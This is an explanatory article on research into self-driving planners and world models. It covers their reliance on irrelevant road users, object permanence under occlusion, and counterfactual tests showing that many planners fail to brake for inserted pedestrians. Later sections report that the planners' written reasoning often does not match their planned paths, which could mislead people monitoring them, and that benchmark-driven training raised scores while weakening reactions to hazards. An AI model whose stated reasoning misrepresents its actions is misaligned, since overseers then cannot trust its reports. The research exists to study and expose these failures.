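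Five people watched each scene and marked every road user that might influence the car. The researchers counted a road user as causal if at least one person marked it, to avoid deleting any that mattered. On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were causal. The researchers deleted the others and measured how the forecast error changed. Each model predicts six paths, and the error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six.

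Across six versions of three models, deleting the irrelevant road users changed the error by an average of 0.07 to 0.23 metres per scene, or 25% to 38% of the original error. The change was small in most scenes, but in some it exceeded a metre, reaching as much as eight metres. In one scene where the car turned right, the model no longer predicted the turn after the deletion.

An ordinary average hides much of this. For one model, MultiPath++, the mean error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because improved forecasts in 43% of scenes partly offset worse ones in most of the rest. The researchers therefore averaged the size of the change, regardless of direction.

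The models distinguished between relevant and irrelevant road users to some extent. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 metres on average, compared with 0.051 metres for an equal number of irrelevant ones. But scenes contain many more irrelevant road users, and deleting all of them changed the error by nearly as much, 0.131 metres.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest several causes. A model may have memorised accidental patterns, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. It may use other vehicles to work out where the road goes, even though it has a map. Nearly empty scenes may also be rare in its training data, in which case the test partly measures how the model handles unfamiliar scenes. Training on more data made the models less sensitive to the deletions, as did randomly removing stationary road users during training. For one model, these random removals cut the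 average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and made its forecasts more accurate.

### What later work found

Some of the road users that people judged irrelevant may have mattered. The labelling instructions did not ask people to trace indirect influence. In a queue of five cars, they needed to mark only the one directly in front, even though the first car could eventually stop them all by braking. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) criticises the benchmark for missing these indirect effects. It also objects that people judged road users one at a time, while the test deletes them together. If two pedestrians block the same path, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both clears the way.

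To label reliably which neighbours affect a person's path, researchers simulated crowds with and without each neighbour. Removing more than two neighbours who were each irrelevant on their own often changed the person's path. Most recent forecasting models were already partly resilient to irrelevant neighbours but had trouble with indirect influences. That trouble may matter more for driving, because a model can miss a hazard such as a pedestrian who makes the next car swerve but never comes near the ego vehicle.

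*Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that first estimates which road users influence which others, then blocks information from the rest. A penalty keeps the number of links small. This made forecasts up to 54% more robust to disturbances from irrelevant road users, without much loss of accuracy. The result is useful progress on specificity, but neither the robustness nor the accuracy measurement is much help in judging the rare cases where the model wrongly blocks a road user.

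The problem is smaller in more recent models but has not gone away. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) repeated the deletion test on two of these models. Removing non-causal road users changed the error by 12.7% and 17.0%, while removing causal ones changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%.

They also measured how much each road user helped a forecast, using the Shapley value. This is the average change in error when the model is given that road user, taken over all the combinations of others it might already have. For a model called QEANet, the error was 1.12 metres with no surrounding road users, 1.05 with all of them, and 0.96 with only the helpful ones. The unhelpful road users therefore cancelled more than half of the possible benefit. A car could not make this selection on the road, because identifying the helpful road users requires knowing the true path.

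Five versions of QEANet, trained from different random starting points, identified the same road users as helpful barely more often than chance would predict. A model that had learned why cars slow down should identify the same road users regardless of its starting point.

Jost and colleagues then added a component that compresses information about surrounding road users. In one model, it reduced the effect of deleting non-causal road users from 17.0% to 14.8% and the effect of deleting causal ones from 72.7% to 65.6%. They count both reductions as gains in robustness, but for a planner, a weaker response to road users who matter could equally be a loss of sensitivity. The researchers acknowledge that the component did not make the model better at telling the two groups apart.

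Vision-language-action models respond to a similar mixture of sensible and odd cues. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) used image-editing software to remove objects one at a time from 210 street scenes, and measured how far each removal shifted the path planned by NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1. Cars, people and traffic lights most often had the largest effect, though in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. Removing a red light shifted the path more than three times as far as removing a green one.

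Such individual cases should be interpreted cautiously. Alpamayo 1 generates its paths partly at random, and when the researchers repeated the test with three random seeds, only 40% of the objects in the top three stayed there. The model also received a single still image from one camera, much less input than it normally uses. Removing an object shows whether it affects the path, but testing whether the car brakes for a pedestrian requires a more specific experiment in which researchers insert or remove a pedestrian.

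### Checking influence against physics

These tests can show that a planner depends on an object, but a person still has to judge whether it should. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces that judgement with a calculation. It checks a trained planner without retraining it, and works on planners that keep a separate entry for each detected object.

It begins by deleting one entry at a time and measuring how far the planned path moves. Dividing by the largest movement in the scene gives each object an influence I between 0 and 1. The method then estimates whether the object could physically affect the ego vehicle:

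plausibility = c × max(π, τ) × ω

- c is the detector's confidence that the object is real.
- π is the overlap between the object's present or predicted position and the ego vehicle's path.
- τ is the urgency, which rises towards 1 as the time to collision gets shorter.
- ω is a weight for the type of object, with higher values for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians.

An object looks suspicious if it has a large influence but a low plausibility:

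combined score = I × (1 − plausibility) × (1 + λv)

Here v measures how much the object's influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain, and λ sets the weight given to that variation. If the object's plausibility is at least 0.6, the method sets its combined score to zero, which protects it from being flagged. The method flags objects with a combined score above 0.5 and can then mask them, which means deleting their entries and planning again.

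The method protects a lorry in the lane ahead because its confidence and overlap are both high. A postbox on the pavement has almost no overlap and no defined time to collision, so the method flags it if the planner slows down for it.

Guo and colleagues first tested this on 400 artificial scenes with a simple planner that they had designed to make mistakes. It braked correctly for vehicles and pedestrians in its path, but also for postboxes, and for billboards in sunny weather. They measured success with F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged objects that really were false cues, with recall, the share of false cues that the method flagged:

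F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

CADET had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.89, for an F1 of 0.92. The next-best method, which flags any object with a large influence on the planner, had an F1 of 0.50. It found 92% of the false cues, but only 34% of the objects it flagged were false cues, because a pedestrian in the road also has a large influence on a good planner.

The researchers also masked the flagged objects and measured two effects, stability and causal response. Stability is high if the plan hardly changes when an irrelevant object appears beside the road. Causal response is the share of tests in which the plan changes in the right direction when something relevant changes, such as the car ahead braking. These correspond roughly to specificity and sensitivity, respectively.

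| What the method masks | F1 | Stability | Causal response | Share of objects masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.82 | 0.69 | – |
| Objects with a large influence | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 38% |
| Objects whose influence varies with conditions | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 27% |
| All physically implausible objects | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Objects flagged by CADET | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 13% |

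Masking objects with a large influence made the planner as stable as CADET did, but it masked real causes too, and the causal response fell from 0.69 to 0.17. The method based on varying influence made a similar error. It flagged pedestrians because the planner was rightly more careful around them at night, which made their influence vary. Measuring only stability would have missed the damage. Masking everything implausible preserved the causal response and gave the highest stability, but most of what it removed had never affected the planner.

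The result demonstrates the principle convincingly, but the test favours the method because the false cues were mostly stationary objects beside the road, which should be easy to identify from paths and collision times. Even in this test, CADET sometimes flagged a slow, distant vehicle as a false cue when it was about to cut in.

The researchers examined a published planner called SparseDrive on 81 frames from real recordings, with about 50 detected objects in each. Physically plausible objects had on average 9.5 times as much influence as implausible ones, so the planner mostly relied on sensible cues. The most influential implausible object in a frame moved the plan about as far as an average plausible one, but this compares the largest of several dozen values with an average, which makes the problem look worse than it is. The researchers sorted objects into the two groups using CADET's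 own plausibility score, because nobody had labelled the real causes.

Masking the flagged objects increased the average distance from the recorded human path from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. Guo and colleagues take this small change as evidence that open-loop distance can't detect reliance on false cues. That is plausible, but the increase also fits a less favourable explanation, that some of the masked objects were useful.

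### A half-hidden pedestrian

The plausibility formula has a weakness that matters for hazards. Suppose a pedestrian is stepping out from behind a van, directly into the ego vehicle's path. The van hides half of her body, so the detector's confidence is only 0.3. Her overlap with the path is 1, the highest possible value, and her class weight is taken as 1. Then

plausibility = 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3

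This is above 0.2, the level below which the method treats an object as implausible, but well short of the 0.6 needed for protection. If she has more influence on the plan than anything else in the scene, and her influence does not vary with conditions, then

combined score = 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7

The threshold is 0.5, so the method masks the person. It does so whenever her influence exceeds 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. She therefore stays in the scene if the planner barely reacts to her, but if it brakes hard because of her, the method deletes her and plans again.

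A higher class weight would help, but it would have to be at least 2 to protect the pedestrian. Guo and colleagues recommend more weight for vulnerable road users but don't give a value. In their test on real recordings, they also checked only objects with a confidence above 0.25. The method would not have checked the pedestrian at 0.24, so a slightly clearer view of her could raise her confidence above the threshold and cause the planner to miss her.

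The error comes from treating the detector's uncertainty as evidence that an object is harmless. Whether a pedestrian can be hit depends on where she is, not on how clearly she appears in the camera image. If 0.3 is a fair estimate of the probability that she is real, it is far above the 0.5% that justified braking for the concrete block in the earlier example. Leaving confidence out of the formula would give her a plausibility of 1 and protect her, but it would also protect false detections in the ego vehicle's path.

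Such errors are tolerable when engineers use CADET as a tool, because a person can look at the flagged pedestrian and see that the planner was right. When a moving car masks objects automatically, nobody makes that check. If the van hides the pedestrian completely, or the detector misses her, she isn't in the planner's list of objects. CADET then can't score or protect her, and it can't add her to the list because it can only remove objects.

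## What models know about hidden objects and impossible events

A planner can't react to a hidden person unless the system has stored a record of her or can infer that someone may be there. Psychologists study expectations about hidden objects in babies. In one test that Quanta Magazine describes, an experimenter hides a glass of water behind a board and then moves the board towards the glass. If the board keeps moving as though the glass weren't there, many six-month-olds are surprised.

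In a violation-of-expectation test, babies watch two scenes in which an object is hidden. The scenes match except that one is physically impossible, and researchers time how long the babies look at each. If the babies look longer at the impossible scene, they probably expected the hidden object to still be there.

### Measuring surprise in a video model

Prediction error takes the place of looking time when researchers test a video model. For a model with an encoder E and a predictor P, such as V-JEPA, the usual formula is

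surprise = average of |P(E(x)) − E(x′)|

where x is the frames so far and x′ is the frames that follow. The test moves through the video in short, overlapping windows and averages the results or takes the highest. In a pair of videos, the one with the higher surprise counts as the model's choice for the impossible one, so guessing scores 50%. The method assumes, as *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) points out, that a model whose predictions capture real physics will have lower errors on possible videos.

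IntPhys, the first major test of this kind, uses simple computer-generated scenes. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) reported in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of the test's pairs. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than an untrained network. V-JEPA was trained on ordinary videos without any physics instruction, and a version trained on only 128 hours of different footage still scored over 70% on every property tested.

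V-JEPA scored lower on two other benchmarks, with 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A smaller version detected objects that vanished or changed shape, but was not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting violations of solidity or impossible collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos. These gaps are serious for a self-driving car, because driving requires knowing what happens when two solid objects meet.

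### IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder with realistic scenes, objects that stay hidden for longer and cameras that sometimes move. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path and either carries straight on or changes direction. Carrying straight on is impossible if a brick blocks the path, and changing direction is impossible if the path is clear. A model therefore can't succeed just by learning that one of the two movements looks odd.

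V-JEPA's score fell from 98% on IntPhys to 54% on the new test. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, had the best model score, 57.5%, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 55.6%. People scored 96.4%. The models' scores are slightly inflated because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. Garrido told Quanta Magazine that V-JEPA 2 can handle only a few seconds of video, and compared its memory to a goldfish's.

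By 2026, the best score had risen to 93.3%. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) achieved it with four encoders trained only on still images. The method encodes each frame separately and measures how smoothly the latents change from one frame to the next. If an object jumps or disappears, the latents tend to change speed or direction abruptly.

Each encoder alone scored only 59% to 62%, and a majority vote scored 77.5%. The 93.3% comes from taking the most confident encoder's answer for each pair. If each of the four encoders is the most confident on a quarter of the pairs, it must be right on about 93% of those pairs and about half of the rest. Confidence would then be a remarkably good guide to which encoder to use.

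A car has no matching video to compare with, so a test on single videos is more relevant. In such a test, the combined method gave a randomly chosen impossible video a higher score than a randomly chosen possible one 82% of the time. That is a strong result for such a simple method, but Internò and colleagues don't claim that the encoders represent physics. The researchers' measures are the same when a video plays backwards, so they can't distinguish a glass that shatters from one that reassembles itself.

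### What prediction error responds to

A high prediction error doesn't always mean something impossible has happened. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, showed this with a sphere falling toward either a solid platform or an opening. The sphere either stops at platform height or falls past it. They calculated V-JEPA 2's average error for each combination.

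| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible, higher error | impossible, lower error |
| Opening | impossible, higher error | possible, lower error |

The error was higher whenever the sphere stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. When Hristov and colleagues set a threshold on separate scenes and applied it to new ones, it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible events, including every case in which the sphere landed normally on the platform.

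They also found that repeating a single frame could produce a higher error than the original video, while changing the colours throughout could lower it. Because tiny changes in the pixels can affect a model's result, Bordes and colleagues supply calibration videos that differ only in details such as moving clouds.

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, told Quanta Magazine that V-JEPA lacks "a proper encoding of uncertainty". When the earlier frames don't determine what will happen next, the model still makes a single prediction and doesn't indicate how far off it might be.

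Suppose a model's error is 2 for a patch of choppy water and 1 for the car ahead. By the simple formula, the water is more surprising. But if errors of about 2 are normal for water and errors of about 0.1 are normal for the car, the car has done something far more unusual. A model that also predicts the typical size of its error, b, can take this into account:

surprise = |error| / b + ln(2b)

This gives 2.4 for the water and 8.4 for the car. Xie and Alanwar (2026) used this kind of formula in *Tracking Is Not Permanence* when they retrained some of V-JEPA 2's predictors, so the gap Friston identified can be filled.

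For a child at the kerb, however, b may be more useful than the surprise. A good model would make b large because she might run or stay where she is. If she then runs, the surprise is modest because the model allowed for it, but b was already large while the car still had time to slow down.

### Does surprise find hazards on the road?

Jaiswal (2026), in *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture*, tested prediction error on 1,322 five-second recordings of real traffic. The model received road users' positions, speeds and directions instead of video. It used the first half of each recording to predict a latent representation of the second half, and Jaiswal measured surprise as the size of the model's error.

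Prediction error was higher on average for turns across traffic than for following another car along a lane. To test whether prediction error could be used to pick out unusual scenes, Jaiswal classed 577 recordings as complex because they had labels such as "near a pedestrian" or "unprotected turn". He ranked all the recordings by surprise and calculated average precision. This is found by working out, at each complex recording, what share of the list up to that point is complex, and then averaging those shares. A random order scores about 0.436, the share of complex recordings in the whole set.

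The model scored 0.512. An untrained copy of the same network scored 0.489, so training accounted for only about 30% of the improvement over chance. Among the top 5% of recordings, the untrained network found more complex ones, though Jaiswal attributes this to chance variation in a small sample.

The results for individual labels are more worrying for anyone who wants to use surprise to detect hazards. "Near multiple pedestrians" had the second-lowest average surprise of the 58 labels, just below "stationary in traffic". Several people walking steadily along a pavement are easy to predict, but driving near them still requires care.

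In *Asleep at the Wheel*, Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026) tested a way to find camera footage that engineers should review, such as clips of reckless driving. They added a small predictor to a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, hid parts of the picture, and measured how badly the predictor filled them in. This method had an average precision of 0.89, compared with 0.50 by chance.

Most of the interesting clips came from different collections of recordings than the routine ones. The predictor had learned what its training collection looked like, and its error was high for clips from elsewhere. When the researchers took all the clips from one collection, the average precision fell to 0.29, compared with 0.24 by chance. A simple classifier trained on human labels scored 0.50 with the same encoder.

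The encoder's output therefore contained useful information that the surprise score did not reflect. The fair test had only 83 clips, and averaging each clip into one list of numbers may have hidden small or brief events. The test also measured error in filling gaps rather than in forecasting. Even so, Pavuluri and colleagues give good reason to distrust any surprise score tested on clips from mixed sources.

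### Dangers that cause no surprise

Better training could improve these results, but one limit follows from the formula itself. Take two continuations of the same video, identical except that a child steps into the road in one of them. The earlier frames are the same, so the prediction is too. The difference in surprise then has an upper limit:

|surprise with child − surprise without child| ≤ average of |E(x′ with child) − E(x′ without child)|

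The right-hand side measures how far the child's step moves the latent representation. If the encoder discards the step, that distance is zero, and the two videos produce the same surprise no matter how good the predictor is.

In the opposite case, the model represents a hazard well and predicts it correctly. If a lorry is stopped in the lane, or a pedestrian walks into the road at a steady pace, the prediction error stays close to zero until the collision. The error measures only how far events differ from the prediction, so it can be low even when the predicted events would injure people.

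The surprise score also comes late, because the system has to observe what happens before it can compare it with its prediction. With Jaiswal's 2.5-second prediction window, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 35 metres before the score was complete. This delay doesn't matter when engineers search old recordings for useful examples, as Jaiswal recommends, but it rules out such a long window for emergency braking.

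Some researchers use surprise in the opposite way, as a reason to ignore sensor data. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) deals with sensors affected by glare, delays or electronic noise. The system chooses the set of sensors whose inferred latent state is closest to the one its world model predicted. If there is only one sensor and its image looks too abnormal, the system drives using the world model's prediction instead.

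In the CARLA driving simulator, this helped the car keep earning rewards as more of its sensors failed. But a child who runs out unexpectedly also makes the observations differ from the prediction. If she is visible to only one camera, the system may get the best match to its prediction by switching that camera off. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that a system can't determine in advance what is noise and what it should act on. Their multi-sensor tests always left at least one sensor unaffected, so the system could check a prediction against good data. However, the tests injected noise and did not include sudden hazards that only one sensor could detect.

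### When a road user disappears from view

A cyclist riding at 5 m/s behind a parked van six metres long is out of sight for 1.2 seconds. Xie and Alanwar tested whether V-JEPA 2 keeps track of an object for that long, using simple animations of a ball moving in a straight line. At a certain moment, they hid the strip of the picture along the ball's path and had the predictor fill in its latents. They then compared the predictor's output with the encoder's latents for two complete versions of the scene, one in which the ball kept moving and one in which it vanished.

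Just after the ball disappeared, the middle-sized of the three V-JEPA 2 models tested produced output closer to the version with the ball in 92% of scenes. About 0.3 seconds later, this had fallen to zero. The result was somewhat better for a ball that had stopped before it was hidden, at 41% on average. When far more of the surrounding picture was also hidden, as in V-JEPA 2's original training, the same model's output stayed closer to the version with the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the output of two other sizes of the model still stopped being closer to it within 0.3 seconds.

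As with the driving clips, the encoder's latents contained information that the predictor did not use. In scenes where a box closed over the ball, a simple classifier could still read the box's contents from the latents 3.5 seconds later. But half a second after the box closed, the predictor's output contained the ball in only 2% of scenes.

This model nevertheless scored 84.2% on IntPhys, which is supposed to test whether a model predicts that hidden objects will persist. Xie and Alanwar then trained its predictor on animations of balls in boxes. The model learned to predict the ball inside the box every time, and its IntPhys score rose to 93.3%. But training without any boxes raised the score just as much, so a high score on IntPhys is poor evidence that a model remembers hidden objects.

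Xie and Alanwar also retrained the predictor on ordinary video, sometimes hiding a block of the picture from a random moment to the end of the clip. This helped, but from 0.8 to 2.4 seconds after the moving ball disappeared, the retrained predictor mostly placed it where it had last been visible. If the same happened with the cyclist, the predictor would place her at the near end of the van when she was about to ride out at the far end. The tests used animations, and the models had no driving training, so a planner built on V-JEPA 2 could do better, but its developers would have to test this directly.

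Conventional tracking handles the cyclist more simply. The software keeps her entry in its list of objects and moves her along at her last known speed:

expected position = last position + speed × time since last seen

The estimate becomes less certain as time passes. If her speed could be anywhere from 3 to 6 m/s, she will appear between 1 and 2 seconds after she disappeared, and she may also stop behind the van. The tracker therefore needs a rule for how long to keep her on its list. If it deletes objects after five missed frames and receives ten frames a second, it drops her after half a second. If it never deletes anything, the list fills with people who are no longer there.

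### Someone who may be behind the van

Tracking doesn't help with a pedestrian whom the car has never detected. A cautious planner can add an imaginary one at the edge of the hidden area and choose a speed that would be safe if she were real. The distance the car needs to stop is

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes, and a is its deceleration. Suppose t is 0.5 seconds, a is 7 m/s², and the car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. It covers 6.9 metres before it brakes and another 13.8 metres while braking, for a total of 20.7 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the car reaches her at about 32 km/h. To stop within 15 metres, it must be travelling at no more than 41 km/h when she appears.

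This limit keeps falling as the car approaches the van. It is 20 km/h at five metres and close to zero right beside the van. Taken literally, the rule would make the car crawl past every parked vehicle.

It doesn't have to be so strict, because the pedestrian also needs time to reach the car's path. Call this time T, which is the sideways gap between the van and the car's path divided by her speed. If she appears when the car is further away than its stopping distance, it can stop. If she appears when the car is closer than v × T, it can keep going, and its front will have passed before she gets there. One of these always applies if the stopping distance is no more than v × T, which simplifies to

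v ≤ 2a × (T − t)

With a gap of one metre and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s, the car can travel at most 11 km/h. If it moves over to leave two metres, the limit rises to 47 km/h. But for a child running at 3 m/s, the limit is only 8 km/h even with the wider gap. The calculation also ignores the possibility that she could run into the side of the car.

The result depends heavily on what the planner assumes about a person hidden from the sensors. A compromise may still be worthwhile, since slowing from 50 to 30 km/h over 40 metres adds only about two seconds and greatly reduces the harm if somebody appears. The planner can also slow down more near a school, where a running child is more likely.

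### Written rules and learned expectations

Some researchers write such common sense into the software as explicit rules. In 2019, Jakob Suchan, Mehul Bhatt and Srikrishna Varadarajan described a system of this kind in *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind*. In one of their examples, a cyclist disappears from view when the car ahead turns right, then reappears.

A neural network first detects the objects in each frame and marks each one with a box. A logic program then searches for an explanation of what changed. When a cyclist's box disappears, the rules allow only certain explanations: she left the field of view, she went behind something, or she is still visible but the detector missed her. Each explanation has conditions. For example, she can have gone behind a car only if their boxes were in the right places. The program chooses the set of explanations with the lowest total penalty, and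 if that set puts her behind the car, the program keeps her in the scene.

This way of reasoning has clear advantages over a learned expectation. The rule that objects don't cease to exist applies to a horse or a fallen wheel as well as to a cyclist, and it needs no recordings of those objects being hidden. It doesn't fade after 0.3 seconds, and an engineer can read why the system concluded that someone was behind the car. But the program can only reason about what the detector gives it. If the detector never found the cyclist, no box disappears, so the program has no disappearance to explain. Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan evaluated the system on standard object-tracking recordings, which can show whether it follows people through occlusion but not whether a car using it would brake in time.

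Other rules apply directly to the driving. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns duties such as keeping a safe distance into formulas. One of its principles is to be careful where visibility is limited. The mathematics can guarantee that a car that follows the rules won't cause a collision, provided its perception is correct and other road users move within assumed limits. The guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs faster than the assumed limit, and neither did the calculation for the van.

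Rules also cover only the cases someone thought to write down. An engineer can add one for a ball that bounces into the road, but would need others for an open car door, an ice cream van and a dog trailing a lead. A learned model can pick up the links between such cues and hazards from recordings, without anyone listing them. It may also learn how much more likely a child is beside an ice cream van than beside a builder's van, which would help a planner choose a speed. For that, its training data must include enough examples of children behind vans, and its predictor must use the information the encoder keeps.

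## From recognising a hazard to braking for it

A self-driving system can retain information about a hazard through every stage described so far and still not respond to it. The cameras record a pedestrian standing in the lane, the encoder preserves that information, and the planner may even write that she is there, yet the planned path runs straight through her. Ordinary recordings rarely reveal this failure because human drivers seldom get into such situations. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) searched nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving recordings, and found only a handful of frames in which a car was still heading at speed towards a stationary obstacle in its path.

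Researchers therefore create these situations with counterfactual pairs, two versions of one scene that differ in a single element. They run the planner on both versions with the same speed, route and random seed, so any difference between the two plans comes from that element. The plan should change if the element is a hazard and stay the same if it is a distractor. Roelofs and colleagues applied the same principle by deleting road users from the input of forecasting models. The newer tests edit the camera images, so they cover every step from pixels to planned path.

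### Objects inserted in the path

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful of these tests. It added an object to each recorded scene at the point the car's front bumper would reach after 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds. The object was a standing pedestrian, a stationary car, or a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s who would reach that point when the car did. Software drew the object into all the relevant camera views and earlier frames, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. The test used 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM and 1,045 from a public set of NVIDIA recordings, with the car travelling at 5 to 40 km/h.

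Most of these collisions are avoidable. A car at speed v that would reach the object in τ seconds is vτ away from it, so the deceleration it needs in order to stop is

a = v² / (2vτ) = v / (2τ)

At 30 km/h with two seconds left, the deceleration needed to stop in time is 2.1 m/s², which is ordinary braking. With half a second left, it is 8.3 m/s², slightly more than the 8 m/s² that the researchers take as the limit on a dry road. They found that braking at this limit could not prevent the collision in 22% of the NAVSIM scenes and 28% of the NVIDIA scenes at half a second, but was always enough at the longer times.

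A plan can also miss the object by luck, for instance because the planner was going to stop anyway. The researchers therefore checked both plans against the edited scene, including the one made without the object in view:

safety gain = share of safe plans with the object in view − share of safe plans without it

A plan counts as safe if it causes no at-fault collision within four seconds and, in the NAVSIM scenes, stays on the drivable area. The table gives the gains in percentage points for objects two seconds away, the easiest case. DriveWAM and SimWAM are world-action models, which developers build by training a video-generating model to plan as well. The others are vision-language-action models.

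| Planner and scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2, NVIDIA | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2, NAVSIM | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| DriveWAM, NAVSIM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| AutoVLA, NAVSIM | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM, NAVSIM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| ReCogDrive, NAVSIM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

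Alpamayo 1.5 had the best result, with a standing pedestrian in the NVIDIA scenes, but 62% of its plans there were still unsafe. When it hit something, it had slowed by up to 10 km/h on average before contact. The four planners at the bottom of the table had slowed by less than 2 km/h. With a crossing pedestrian, 35% of AutoVLA's pairs of plans differed by less than five centimetres on average.

The Alpamayo models were at a disadvantage in the NAVSIM scenes, where they received images from fewer cameras than usual, with frames half a second apart instead of a tenth of a second. All six planners are research models with published weights. A robotaxi such as Waymo's also has lidar, radar and a separate layer that checks each proposed path, so these figures can't be applied to it.

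The planners may have ignored the objects because they looked artificial. A standard object detector found them in 99.3% of the front-camera images, so they were recognisable, but a planner might still treat them differently from real ones. A test using images of real vehicles addresses this concern better. Theodoridis and colleagues took 308 scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 metres ahead and changed only the speed reported to the planner, so that the car appeared to be heading for a collision. They tested the three planners that receive a single frame, because a single image would not conflict with the false speed. With the collision 1.5 seconds away, at most 1% of the plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² would have been enough. At two seconds, between 23% and 29% were safe.

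### What the planner writes and where it drives

The Alpamayo models write a sentence of reasoning before they plan. When a pedestrian appeared in the vehicle's path, the sentence usually changed to call for slowing down or stopping because of her, but the plan usually didn't slow the vehicle enough to avoid her. With inserted cars, part of the failure was in recognising the hazard. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5 most often wrote that it should keep its distance, as if the car were moving.

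Theodoridis and colleagues tested how much the written reasoning affects the path by swapping the reasoning between the two versions of each scene. The planner received images of the empty road with the warning about a pedestrian, or images of the pedestrian with the reasoning written for the empty road. Adding the pedestrian to the images improved safety more than adding the warning to the text. The reasoning still had some influence, since the matching text made the plans safer when the pedestrian was visible.

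The reasoning text has little influence on the plan, even when it is explicit. The researchers replaced it with an order to stop fully and immediately because of the object ahead. For objects two seconds away, this raised Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free plans by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the object, but more than half of the plans still ended in a collision. For Alpamayo 2, none of the replacement texts changed the share by more than 2.6 points.

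Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) also examined steering in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would go left or right in 155 scenes, and its path ended on that side in 71 of them, about as often as expected by chance. This test is somewhat strict, because a car that moves slightly left on a road bending right still ends up on the right. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes, but deleting the text moved the path more than twice as far as rewriting the decision in it. The match therefore doesn't show that the text determines the path, since the same images could produce both.

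So a person who reads the reasoning to check whether a car is about to brake could be misled. Good answers about a scene aren't a reliable guide either. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 7,285 questions about which things in a scene affect the car, which could later affect it, and which are distractors. Across the models, the share of correct answers barely correlated with the accuracy of the planned paths (−0.1), though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

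The ten driving models in that study were on average seven points more accurate on questions about real causes than on questions about distractors. Chembu and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to blame whatever stands out. These models tend to give harmless objects too much weight when answering questions, whereas the planners in the insertion tests did not take enough account of real hazards when planning a path. Making the models' answers less sensitive to distractors would therefore not necessarily make the car brake for a hazard.

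### Higher scores, weaker reactions

Versions of ReCogDrive and SimWAM from several stages of training are public, so Theodoridis and colleagues could see when the reactions got weaker. The table shows the NAVSIM score at each stage and the safety gain for objects two seconds away, in scenes where the car was travelling below 20 km/h.

| Planner and training stage | NAVSIM score | Gain, standing pedestrian | Gain, stationary car |
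|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, language model trained on driving | 84.1 | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| ReCogDrive, after imitation learning | 86.5 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| ReCogDrive, after reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM, after imitation learning | 90.3 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| SimWAM, after reinforcement learning | 91.9 | 1.3 | 4.1 |

Every stage raised the benchmark score and lowered the reaction to hazards. This is probably because NAVSIM consists mostly of uneventful scenes and awards points for progress, so training for a higher score does little to preserve the planner's readiness to brake. The evidence is limited to two planners, and ReCogDrive's largest drop coincided with a change to the component that produces the path. Still, the pattern suggests that choosing a planner by its score could mean choosing one that reacts less to hazards.

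A student project at Carnegie Mellon University also attributes the failures of another planner, RAP, to training data rather than perception. RAP responded correctly in 12.8% of scenes with a single pedestrian and 29.5% of scenes with larger groups. The students suggest that it responds partly to how conspicuous people are, which would put a child on her own at greater risk.

### Taking the pedestrian out

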